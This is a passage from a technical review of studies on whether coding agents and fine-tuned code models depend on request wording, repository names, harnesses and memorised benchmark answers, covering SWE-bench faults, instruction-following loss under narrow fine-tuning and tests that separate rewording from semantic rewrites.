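A text-to-SQL model answers once from a question and a schema, while a coding agent works over many steps on a request about a whole repository, the files that make up a software project. At each step the model picks an action, such as searching the files, editing one or running the tests, and sees the result before it picks the next. A program called the harness, or scaffold, carries out these actions. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the harness also supplies the model's standing instructions, defines its tools and selects how much of the history the model sees.

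The extra steps should make wording matter less. If a request mentions a "telephone" and the code uses `phone`, the agent can search again, whereas a model that writes one function from a docstring has only the docstring. But training can make an agent depend on other things, such as the names in popular repositories or the commands of a particular harness.

Most evaluations of coding agents use SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, or the newer SWE-bench Pro. The agent gets an issue report (a bug report or feature request from the project's history) and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. An agent resolves a task if every test passes, so the share of tasks it resolves in one attempt corresponds to pass@1.

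### Short requests and missing details

An issue report can run to several paragraphs, while a developer might, in Kim and colleagues' example, just type "this crashes on empty input—fix it". Garg, Steenhoek and Huang had already rewritten issue reports in this developer style for their benchmark *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025). Kim and colleagues object that those rewrites changed several properties of a request at once, so a lower score could come from the wording or from missing details.

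To separate the effect of style from the effect of missing information, the researchers built 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Pro. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences of each bug report into the observed failure, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the bug, the software environment, and anything else. It then rewrote them in the casual style of real requests, but kept code, error messages and file paths. The researchers could then change the style alone or remove one kind of information at a time.

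When the requests contained as little information as real ones, all seven models resolved fewer tasks. The average share of tasks resolved fell from 46.8% to 40.4%, and the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The loss was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for feature requests (3.7 points). The table shows the sources of the loss on bug fixes, averaged over the four models in the detailed comparison.

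| Request | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Original issue report | 56.2% |
| Same information in a casual style | 56.2% |
| Without miscellaneous information | 54.5% |
| Also without the environment | 55.2% |
| Also without the steps to reproduce | 54.4% |
| Also without the desired behaviour | 46.4% |

The casual style made no difference on average, and about eight of the ten points were lost in the last step. This makes sense because an agent can often reproduce a bug by running the code, but the code may not show what should happen instead. A function that crashes on an empty list could return zero, return nothing or raise a clearer error, and the hidden tests may accept only one of these.

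For feature requests, the change in style accounted for 1.8 points of a total loss of about 4.5. The effect ranged from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 3.9, and none of the style comparisons was statistically significant for either type of task. Wording could therefore still have a small effect on feature requests. The rewrites kept the file paths and error messages, which are probably the most useful search terms in a report, so the experiment shows little about users who describe a problem without them.

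*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks with command-line and similar tools. It made the goal, context or constraints of each task either ambiguous or absent, and removing the information lowered success more than making it ambiguous in all three cases. When the constraints were ambiguous or absent, agents completed almost as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that obeyed the constraints fell by 73 percentage points. Some of these failures were unavoidable, because an agent can hardly obey a constraint it hasn't been told about.

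Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Newer results exist for incomplete requests, but not for reworded ones. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) based 100 tasks on paid software jobs and let each agent question a simulated client before it started to program. GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% when asked about the requirements afterwards, so misunderstood requirements probably explain only some of its failures. Each task had only one opening request, so the study did not test whether different wording would change the scores.

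### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

OpenAI has withdrawn its support for both benchmarks that Kim and colleagues relied on. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) cites faulty tests and leaked answers as the reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified.

Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, 16% of the benchmark. The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the issue report. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails.

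The leaks were just as serious. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix for some tasks. Gemini could recite details of the problem and the fix from a task's identification number alone. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue report did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software.

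OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review that combined AI agents with a human researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, which makes it hard for other researchers to exclude the broken ones.

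Faults of this kind can hide or exaggerate an effect of wording. Suppose that rewording lowers an agent's score by 10 points on the 70% of tasks that are sound, and that no reasonable solution can pass the tests for the other 30%. The faulty tasks fail under both wordings, so the measured loss is only 7 points. Tests that accept incomplete fixes can also hide a loss. Strict tests can exaggerate one, because an issue report may contain the exact name that a test requires. If rewording removes that name, an agent may understand the request and still fail.

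If the answers leaked into an agent's training data, comparing its results on original and reworded requests can understate or overstate how much it depends on wording. The agent may still recognise a lightly reworded request and recall the fix, as with the memorised Python tasks, while a heavier rewrite can remove the cue that triggers recall.

### Repositories with different names and code

In an agent's task, the repository can also serve as a cue. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore changed both the issue reports and the code in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the code does. A language model reworded each report, and a second model and a human engineer checked the result. The researchers replaced names consistently in the report and repository shown to the agent (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), so that searching for a name from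 the report would still find the right code. They also reordered functions within files and rewrote the code around the bug.

The table gives the share of tasks resolved without any changes, then the change in percentage points.

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reworded issue report | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| New names | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
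| New order within files | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Rewritten code around the bug | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| All four | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |

Rewording again had little or no effect, and the one drop was not statistically significant. With the new names, every model scored at least 6 points lower. Chen and colleagues attribute this to memory, and in a separate check they found that each model could recall specific details of more than 65% of the tasks. Another possible explanation is that the renamed code is harder to understand, since `LedgerSuite` is a misleading name for a set of database queries.

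To test whether the changes made the tasks harder, they gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It resolved 17.3% of them both with the original repositories and with all four changes. This favours memory as the explanation for the loss on SWE-bench Verified, but 17.3% is only 19 tasks. A proportional loss here would have been four or five tasks, which chance variation could easily hide.

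Success rates also don't measure the extra work that unfamiliar names cause. With all four changes, DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 100 actions per task instead of 46. In one case, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

More natural names may do less harm. Drăgoi (2026), in *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, had GPT-5 mini suggest suitable replacements for about 900 names in each of 25 Java tasks. Some versions of the tasks also had restructured code. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, showed no drop in success rate, but the results varied so much from run to run that Drăgoi could not rule one out.

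In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) dealt with this variation by running each agent 20 times on the original version of a task and once on each of 20 altered versions. They used 54 tasks, four models and two harnesses. Their changes mostly affected the structure of the code, and some added useless code that contained words from the issue report and acted as a decoy when the agent searched. The loss averaged about 2 points and was statistically significant in six of the 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark.

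Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest loss, 6.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, but three tasks accounted for about two thirds of it. A model's robustness could also depend on the harness it ran in. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, and 5.5 points in OpenCode.

### Unfamiliar tools

None of these results shows that narrow training made the agents dependent on names or code structure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose which tasks, wordings and harnesses they used to train their models, so any link between those models' results and narrow training is an inference. Open models with published fine-tuning data provide more direct evidence, but it concerns the harness, not the wording of requests.

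Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested four fine-tuned open models and their base models. The two fine-tuned models in the table, SWE-Lego and Nebius, were trained on recordings of agents working in a harness called OpenHands. The table's scores are on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
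| SWE-Lego, fine-tuned from Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius, fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

The Nebius model fits the narrow-training hypothesis well. Fine-tuning raised its score by 24.5 points in OpenHands and 19.2 in Claude Code, but by only 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego fits less well, because it gained more in mini-SWE-agent, which it had not been trained on, than in OpenHands. In OpenCode it did worse than before fine-tuning because the harness could not parse its commands, so most of its attempts contained no usable action. This formatting failure does not show that the model had lost its ability to fix bugs.

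Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning caused the differences between harnesses, because the original models' scores varied less. Those scores did vary less in percentage points, but the relative losses are mixed. Between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its score before fine-tuning and 29% after it, while Qwen3-30B lost 44% before and 59% after. Most of the OpenHands scores come from other groups' reports, so differences in set-up may have affected the comparison.

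Thangarajah and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful attempts recorded in Claude Code, each of which began with a written plan. Without a separate planning step at test time, the model gained 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. They present this as a skill that transfers to new harnesses. Some of the gain probably does transfer, but well over half was specific to Claude Code, and the 1.6 points in OpenCode represent only eight tasks.

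A trained model can also lose accuracy without its usual tools simply because the tools were useful. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) changed the tools and automatic feedback along with the model during reinforcement learning. Removing the tools and feedback afterwards lowered pass@1 by up to 7.7 points. The model may have become dependent on them, but they might also have helped an untrained model.

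Evidence from outside programming is mixed on whether the training method affects how much a model depends on wording. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) tested models that choose and call software tools, and concludes that SFT makes them rely more on particular symbols as training continues, while RL keeps accuracy steadier. Yet when the instructions became vaguer, the final SFT model kept 95% of its accuracy and the final RL model kept 82%.

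Larger models may adapt to a new harness more easily. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a simpler harness designed for a 4-billion-parameter model that had trouble with the tools in an existing harness. The much larger MiniMax-M2.5 scored 66.5% with both harnesses.

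## Why would fine-tuning tie a skill to particular wording?

SWE-Lego, the agent model that did worse in OpenCode after fine-tuning than before, learned from recordings of a single harness. The prompt presumably gave the same rules for writing a command in every recording, so the model could learn to write commands without referring to those rules. A model can learn to ignore any part of a prompt that stays the same throughout training.

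### What the training loss leaves open

Split each training prompt into a part $c$ that never changes and a part $z_i$ that does. The SFT loss is then

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid c, z_i).$$

When every training prompt contains the same wording $c$, the loss depends only on how the model answers prompts with that wording. Suppose that every prompt in a training set begins "Write a Python function". One model uses the word "Python" to choose the language, and another writes Python whatever language the prompt names. The two differ only when a prompt specifies another language, such as JavaScript. If both give the same probabilities to the reference answers, they have the same loss, and training cannot favour either.

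A model that could write JavaScript on request before fine-tuning may stop doing so afterward, probably because the same parameters produce its answers to those requests and to the ones in the training set. An update that makes Python more probable after a training request will usually also make it more probable after a request for JavaScript, and the training set has no JavaScript examples to counteract this.

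In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on new data of the same kind but fails under other conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and when the shapes appeared elsewhere it did no better than guessing. It could also have used the shapes, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the training pictures showed which rule the researchers intended.

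A memorised answer works only on trained tasks, while a shortcut also works on held-out tasks from the same source. For example, always writing Python would not lower a model's accuracy on held-out prompts that all ask for Python. An experimenter has to change the prompt to find the shortcut.

### Old answers to new instructions

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this mechanism directly in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, though on puzzles and arithmetic, not code. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two games. For Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid, the training data was 3,981 positions, each with a good next move. For General Points, in which a player combines four playing cards into a formula that equals 24, it was 10,000 problems.

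During fine-tuning, the instructions never varied. The Sokoban moves were always "Up", "Down", "Left" and "Right", and a jack, queen or king always counted as 10. At test time, the prompt renamed the moves, for example to 1 for up and 2 for down, or made the three face cards worth 5 or 7. The new names are an interface change, while the new card values are a semantic rewrite because they change which formula is correct.

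As training went on, success under the new instructions typically rose briefly and then dropped to almost zero. Lin and colleagues also measured whether the answers followed the instructions, regardless of whether they solved the problem. A Sokoban answer was valid if it used one of the new names, and a card answer was valid if it used the new values in a legal formula. Validity started high and fell quickly, so the models could follow the new instructions at first but stopped doing so during training.

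Lin and colleagues built "fake environments" to find out what the models were doing instead. In these, the prompt gives the new instructions but the scoring follows the old ones. For example, if the best move is up and the prompt calls that move "1", a model that writes "Up" fails the ordinary test but passes the fake one.

| Model and task | Original instructions | New instructions | New instructions, old scoring |
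|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sokoban | 98% | 0% | 93% |
| Llama, Sokoban | 92% | 0% | 90% |
| Llama, cards | 71% | 0% | 68% |
| Qwen, cards | 61% | 23–25% | 1% |

A model that had lost its skill at Sokoban would fail under either scoring rule. Success requires getting the box onto the target within 30 steps, which such a model could hardly do 93% of the time by luck. Qwen was still choosing good moves but writing them in the old vocabulary. Llama did the same on both tasks.

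Qwen's results on the cards don't fit this explanation. It almost never used the old values, and it solved about a quarter of the problems with the new ones, so it must have used the new instruction at least some of the time. Something other than reliance on the old values has to explain most of its fall from 61%. The unfamiliar sums may have been harder for it.

### Varying the instructions

Lin and colleagues' explanation, which they call the frozen-prompt hypothesis, implies that varying the instructions during training should prevent the failure. They therefore replaced the names of the four Sokoban moves with new random words in each example and stated in the prompt what each word meant. For the cards, they used several sets of values, such as 8 for all three face cards, or 7, 8 and 9.

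With new Sokoban names, Qwen's success rate rose from zero to between 84% and 92%, and Llama's from zero to between 85% and 91%. With new card values, Llama's rose from zero to between 64% and 72%, and Qwen's from about 24% to about 70%. Under the old scoring, both models now got 0% on both tasks. Qwen's success rate with the original Sokoban instructions fell from 98% to 91%, while both models improved on the original card problems. For each method, Lin and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best average over the tests, which slightly inflates all the scores but cannot account for changes of this size.

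This is strong evidence that the unvarying instructions caused the failure on Sokoban. But the new training changed the correct answers as well as the wording. If Lin and colleagues had only paraphrased "write Up to move up" in twenty ways, a model that always wrote "Up" to move up would still have scored perfectly. Adding paraphrases to a code model's training set may therefore do less than these results suggest, unless some of the instructions also call for different programs.

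The gains were also limited to following the instructions. When face cards were worth 12, a value the models had not been trained on, varied training raised Qwen's success only from 7% to 9%. On a larger Sokoban grid, its success fell from 64% to 53%.

Fixed instructions do not always lead to this failure. In another run with fixed instructions, the training answers included step-by-step reasoning, and both models solved at least 90% of the problems with face cards worth 5 or 7. This is possibly because the model writes out the value of each card before using it, so it has to take the value from the prompt. The reasoning helped less on Sokoban, where Qwen succeeded 80% of the time with numbered moves but only 22% with arbitrary symbols.

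Lin and colleagues also tried a penalty for moving the parameters far from their original values. At one setting, Qwen kept 99% success with the original Sokoban instructions and reached 67% with numbered moves, but only 17% with lettered moves. Qwen could evidently learn to play without losing all of its ability to follow instructions.

### When ignoring an instruction does no harm

Narrow training could make a model less sensitive to the wording of a fixed instruction. If the model learns to ignore the instruction, rewording it should not change the model's answers.

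Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, found that fine-tuning on a single instruction can make a passage-ranking model less sensitive to rewording. Choi fine-tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using the same instruction every time, and then tested them with ten paraphrases of it. Before fine-tuning, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's ranking score ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 across the paraphrases, where 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning with the shorter of two instructions, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.55. The standard deviation across paraphrases fell by 54% to 71% in the 1.7B and 4B models. The 8B model, whose scores already varied little, showed no reliable change.

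The smaller models may have stopped using the instruction, or they may have become better at the task and needed it less. Swapping the meanings of the labels "Relevant" and "Irrelevant" in the prompt would show which explanation is right, since a model that ignored the instruction would get most answers wrong.

The frozen-prompt hypothesis cannot by itself explain why accuracy falls when a programming task is reworded. The opening "Write a function to" may stay fixed, but the description after it differs from task to task, and the model has to use it. If rewording the description lowers accuracy, the model must be taking a shortcut within it, such as relying on a few familiar words. Early text-to-SQL models did this when they matched words to column names.

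Some fine-tuned code models seem to neglect extra instructions. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared eight public models fine-tuned for coding with the models they came from. Average pass@1 on LiveCodeBench rose from 20.1% to 55.5%. But on IFEval, which tests simple instructions about the form of an answer, the share of prompts answered in full compliance fell from 75.0% to 45.1%. When a coding prompt also asked for exactly three comment lines, compliance was 19.1% for the fine-tuned models, compared with 31.5% for the originals. These are added requirements, so the results don't measure a rewording gap. The eight models also had different training data, so it is hard to say whether uniform prompts caused the declines.

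Tang and colleagues had more control when they trained three models themselves to estimate nutrients from English descriptions of meals. After training, one model answered the message "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. On average, the models recognised 98.8% of messages unrelated to food as unrelated before training, but only 22.6% afterwards. All the training prompts had described food, so training had never required the models to check whether a message did.

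### Fast suppression and slow loss

A model that stops doing something may still have the knowledge to do it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial language with several equivalent expressions for each symbol. They trained small models on the whole language, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the expressions.

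The models soon stopped writing the removed expressions. But when one appeared in the input, they still represented it internally in nearly the same way as its permitted equivalents and could use it to predict what came next. This ability took orders of magnitude more training steps to fade.

Luo and colleagues explain the two speeds by the way training moves the parameters. With the optimiser they used, each step has a size of roughly $\eta$, the learning rate. If the steps all push in the same direction, the distance after $t$ steps is about $\eta t$. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the distance is only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The training data push steadily against writing the removed expressions, but only random drift damages the representations. The numbers of steps needed therefore scale as

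$$t_{\text{suppression}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{loss}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}.$$

Halving the learning rate should double the time to suppression and quadruple the time until the representations are lost. Runs at three learning rates matched both predictions. Luo and colleagues also changed the training loss so that the steady push died away once the models stopped writing the removed expressions. The representations still faded on the same schedule.

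A 34-million-parameter model trained on English and French behaved similarly. When fine-tuned on English alone, it stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps, but its representations of French deteriorated only later. Luo and colleagues then trained it on both languages again, starting from different points in the English-only fine-tuning. The model from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately, while models from step 1,000 or later needed almost as much training as one that had never seen French.

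They also tested two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They took 835,104 public Python files and converted all indentation to four spaces, or all formatted strings to one modern style, without changing what the programs did. After fine-tuning the models on a single style, they measured how often the models wrote the removed styles and how well the models still represented and used code written in those styles. Again, writing the old styles faded before the ability to read them, but only "in limited cases". They did not test whether the code models could recover the old styles, so the closest evidence on recovery is how quickly French returned.

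These models had to give up a style of output, whereas rewording a prompt changes the input. The result still matters for prompts because it means a model can keep understanding a form it no longer produces. An earlier paper, *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024), reports a similar result. Training on random labels made models fail at a task, but a simple classifier could still read the right answers from their internal activations about as well as before. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model can use it.

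### Dependence on answer templates

In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) propose that instruction-tuned models depend on a small stock of answer templates. They gave seven such models 40 questions, with and without small restrictions such as a ban on commas or the word "the". GPT-4o compared the answers and rated the restricted ones 17% to 48% less comprehensive, depending on the model. Ten human raters found similar losses in the three models they judged.

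This is almost the reverse of the failure in Sokoban, where Lin and colleagues' models kept their skill but disobeyed the new instruction. The models here mostly obeyed the new instruction but gave worse answers.

The models wrote longer answers when they worked in two steps. When Llama-3.1-8B answered freely and then rewrote its answer without commas or without "the", it kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when it had to follow the ban from the start. For Qwen-2.5-7B the figures were 59% and 13%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the models had the ability but failed to plan a full answer. This is plausible, but in the second step the models also had an instruction to stay comprehensive and a long answer to work from, and either could explain some of the recovery.

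A simple classifier could also predict the length of an answer from the model's internal state before the model had written anything. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the bans shortened answers so much that a classifier could predict length fairly well just by detecting whether the prompt contained a ban.

The comparison with base models is the best evidence that tuning causes the effect. Under the same restrictions, the base versions of three of the models changed by +7%, −8% and −11%. But base models are also worse at following instructions, and a ban on commas doesn't affect the answers of a model that ignores it. Their unrestricted answers were also poorer. The study rated chat answers, so the size of the effect may be quite different for programs that have to pass tests.

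### What each explanation predicts for code

A code model that does worse on altered prompts may be ignoring part of the prompt, may have stopped giving a kind of answer it can still produce, or may have lost the knowledge it needs. These explanations can overlap, since training can also suppress the habit of following instructions, but they make different predictions.

| Test on the fine-tuned model | Ignored instructions | Suppressed behaviour | Lost knowledge |
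|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the prompt without changing its meaning | Little or no loss | A loss if the new wording no longer prompts the usual answer | A loss |
| Change the meaning, then run the old tests | Many of the wrong programs pass | No clear prediction | Few of them pass |
| Let the model answer, then revise | Little help if it ignores the request again | Much of the skill returns | Little help |
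| Retrain briefly on varied prompts | Fast recovery | Fast recovery | Slow recovery |

Running the old tests on the answers to a semantic rewrite would be a fake environment for code, and Zhang and colleagues' memorised Python tasks could be used for this. Rewording hardly affected their Qwen model, and its answers to the semantic rewrites moved closer to the old solutions, as one would expect of a model that overlooks changes in the prompt. But it still solved almost as many rewrites as before training, so it cannot have overlooked the changes every time. Its wrong answer to the rewritten rectangle task also differed from the old solution, `l * b`, and would fail both the old and the new tests.

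SWE-Lego's failure in OpenCode may be closer to the Sokoban case, since it wrote unreadable commands, as it would if it was still using OpenHands's format. Translating those commands into OpenCode's format and running them would show whether it had still chosen sensible actions.

Retraining needs a control, because a capable model may learn an ability quickly even if no trace of it remains. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes a suitable control, a model whose pretraining never included the ability. The paper compares it with a model that lost the ability through fine-tuning and regained it through further training. Luo and colleagues made the same comparison for French.

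Further training doesn't always restore the accuracy a model loses through narrow fine-tuning. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on questions about its own behaviour. The model did badly on types of question outside its training, and a later stage of reinforcement learning did not restore the lost accuracy.

Retraining would be a good way to test why Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lost accuracy on docstrings in the study by Chang and colleagues. The model ended up doing better on the shorter instructions, so it still had much of the programming skill. If a few hundred steps of training on other docstrings brought the score back, suppression would be the better explanation. If the score rose only slowly, the model had probably lost some of what it needed to work from docstrings.

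## Has the model learned the task or its surface form?

A fine-tuned model that solves a reworded task may have worked out the program from the prompt, or it may have recognised the task and recalled an answer. Either way, the program passes the tests, so an experimenter can't distinguish the two by rewording alone. They also have to change what the prompt asks for while keeping most of its words, and check whether the program changes to match.

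### Changing the words and changing the meaning

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses invariance tests and directional expectation tests in a general method for examining language models. An invariance test makes a change to the input that should not affect the output, while a directional expectation test makes one that should shift the output in a known direction.

One model tested was BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. It was right 91% of the time on ordinary test data. Replacing words with synonyms changed its judgement in only 13% of cases, so that test alone would have made it seem fairly reliable. But when two questions differed only in "before" and "after", as in "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?", it wrongly judged them to be the same 98% of the time.

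For code, the same-meaning test uses a reworded prompt and the original unit tests. The changed-meaning test uses a prompt rewritten to change the task, along with new unit tests. A model can pass or fail each test, so each task has four possible results.

| Reworded prompt | Semantic rewrite | What one can say | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | Solved | The program follows the meaning under these two changes | A larger change may still cause a failure |
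| Solved | Failed | Success doesn't depend on the exact sentence | Recall of the old answer, or a rewrite that is too hard |
| Failed | Solved | The model has much of the skill, but wording affects its use | A faulty rewording, or answers that vary from run to run |
| Failed | Failed | Very little | Recall tied to the exact prompt, or too little skill |

A model that has memorised the answer to a task can usually still solve the task when it is reworded, but tends to fail when the task is rewritten to need a different answer. Zhang and colleagues found this in a 2025 experiment on tasks the models had been trained on. Memorised answers also carry over from a reworded task to the original, as Yang and colleagues showed by training CodeLlama models on reworded HumanEval tasks.

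A model can also fail on a changed prompt and still have the skill. When the prompt renamed the moves, the Sokoban models still chose good ones but failed because they wrote the old names. New wording can even help. Akli and colleagues suggest that renaming a variable from `s` to `seq` sometimes stopped a model from retrieving an incorrect memorised solution.

A failure on a semantic rewrite is more informative if the experimenter also records what the wrong program does. *DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this for Codex on 20 problems from numpy-100, a set of exercises whose solutions appear several thousand times on GitHub. Codex solved 72.5% of them as written and 50.8% after changes that left the reference solution the same. When the changes altered the meaning, for example by asking for the minimum instead of the maximum, it solved 23.6% and still gave the original answer in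 36% of cases. So a little under half of its failures on these semantic rewrites were recall of the original answer. However, 20 problems is a small sample, and some of the same-meaning changes altered the surrounding code as well as the description.

Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, call the return of an old answer "reversion". They measured it on a related task, predicting a program's output instead of writing a program. They changed one small element of each program, for example `<` to `<=`, and checked whether the model gave the output of the unchanged version. On common list-processing functions, DeepSeek-Coder 33B correctly predicted the output of 91.7% of the original programs and 37.3% of the altered ones, and its reversion rate on the altered programs was 54.0%. On randomly generated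 programs, which it is very unlikely to have seen, its accuracy was about 46% for both versions, and it rarely reverted. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, was almost perfect on everything and never reverted. On this task, the dependence on familiar programs had nearly disappeared from the best models by early 2025.

### Rewriting a task by one step

Unlike those two studies, the 2026 edition of Zhang and colleagues' paper compares models before and after narrow fine-tuning, and tests them on tasks outside the fine-tuning data.

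GPT-5 wrote the semantic rewrites. It received a prompt and its reference solution, changed one core element of the solution's logic, and wrote a new prompt with the same inputs and as much of the old phrasing as possible. One MBPP+ task is to convert a decimal number to binary, so 8 becomes "1000". In the rewrite, the digits must be in reverse order, so 8 becomes "0001". The reference solution changes from `bin(n).replace("0b","")` to `bin(n)[2:][::-1]`. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved the original and failed the rewrite.

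GPT-5 also checked whether each new prompt matched its solution and was about as difficult as the original. Each new solution had to pass its own unit tests. Four programmers then reviewed every pair without seeing any model's results. They accepted 97.6% of the MBPP+ pairs and 94.9% of the BigCodeBench pairs on the first attempt, and the rest were rewritten again.

Zhang and colleagues summarise the results in a Harmful Memorization Index:

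$$\text{HMI} = \overline{S} \times \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{A_{\text{rewritten}}}{A_{\text{original}}}\right).$$

$\overline{S}$ is the average similarity, from 0 to 1, between the programs a model writes for the rewrites and the old reference solutions. Similarity is the mean of two measures, one based on syntax trees and one on the number of edits it takes to turn one program into the other. The second factor is the relative drop in accuracy from the originals to the rewrites. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B solved 59 of 228 original BigCodeBench tasks and 37 of the rewrites, a relative drop of 1 − 37/59 = 0.373. Its average similarity was 0.192, so its index was 0.192 × 0.373 = 0.072.

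The index improves on the 2025 score by multiplying the components instead of adding them, so it is high only if a model both loses accuracy and writes something like the old solution. Larger Qwen models often wrote programs closer to the old solutions than smaller ones did, but they generally lost less accuracy. Zhang and colleagues reasonably treat this similarity as harmless reuse of common code. They don't calculate the index for models that solve under 10% of the original tasks or fewer than 50 of them, because the relative drop in accuracy is then too unstable.

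### How much of the drop comes from rewording?

GPT-5 wrote the new prompts but not the original ones, so part of the drop might come from GPT-5's writing style. As a control, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 reword every original prompt without changing the task. The table gives the relative drop in accuracy for each model.

| Qwen2.5-Instruct | MBPP+, reworded | MBPP+, rewritten | BigCodeBench, reworded | BigCodeBench, rewritten |
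|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0 | 0.270 | Too weak to score | Too weak to score |
| 1.5B | 0 | 0.211 | 0 | 0.581 |
| 3B | 0 | 0.102 | 0.045 | 0.473 |
| 7B | 0 | 0.085 | 0.088 | 0.483 |
| 14B | 0 | 0.041 | 0.061 | 0.369 |
| 32B | 0 | 0 | 0.076 | 0.386 |
| Mean | 0.000 | 0.118 | 0.054 | 0.459 |

Changing the meaning clearly lowered these models' accuracy far more than changing the words. On MBPP+, all six models scored 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points higher on GPT-5's wording than on the original, but the effect of rewording is listed as zero because the formula counts any gain as zero. On BigCodeBench, rewording probably lowered the larger models' accuracy slightly. The 7B model solved 38 fewer of the 1,140 tasks after rewording.

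All six are released general-purpose models. The control includes no Coder model and none of the models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned, so it can't show whether fine-tuning makes rewording more harmful. It supports the narrower claim that GPT-5's wording was not the main reason these models did worse on the rewrites.

It also leaves out that the reworded tasks kept their original unit tests, while the BigCodeBench rewrites needed new ones. If some of the new tests require details that the new prompts don't mention, as OpenAI found on SWE-bench, correct programs will fail them. This problem is less likely on MBPP+, where Zhang and colleagues kept the old test inputs and calculated new outputs from the new solutions, and the drop there was much smaller. But BigCodeBench's tasks are also harder, so the comparison doesn't show that the tests caused its larger drop. Writing new tests for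 the original BigCodeBench tasks as well, and scoring the original programs with them, would show how much the tests contribute.

### Fine-tuning and held-out rewrites

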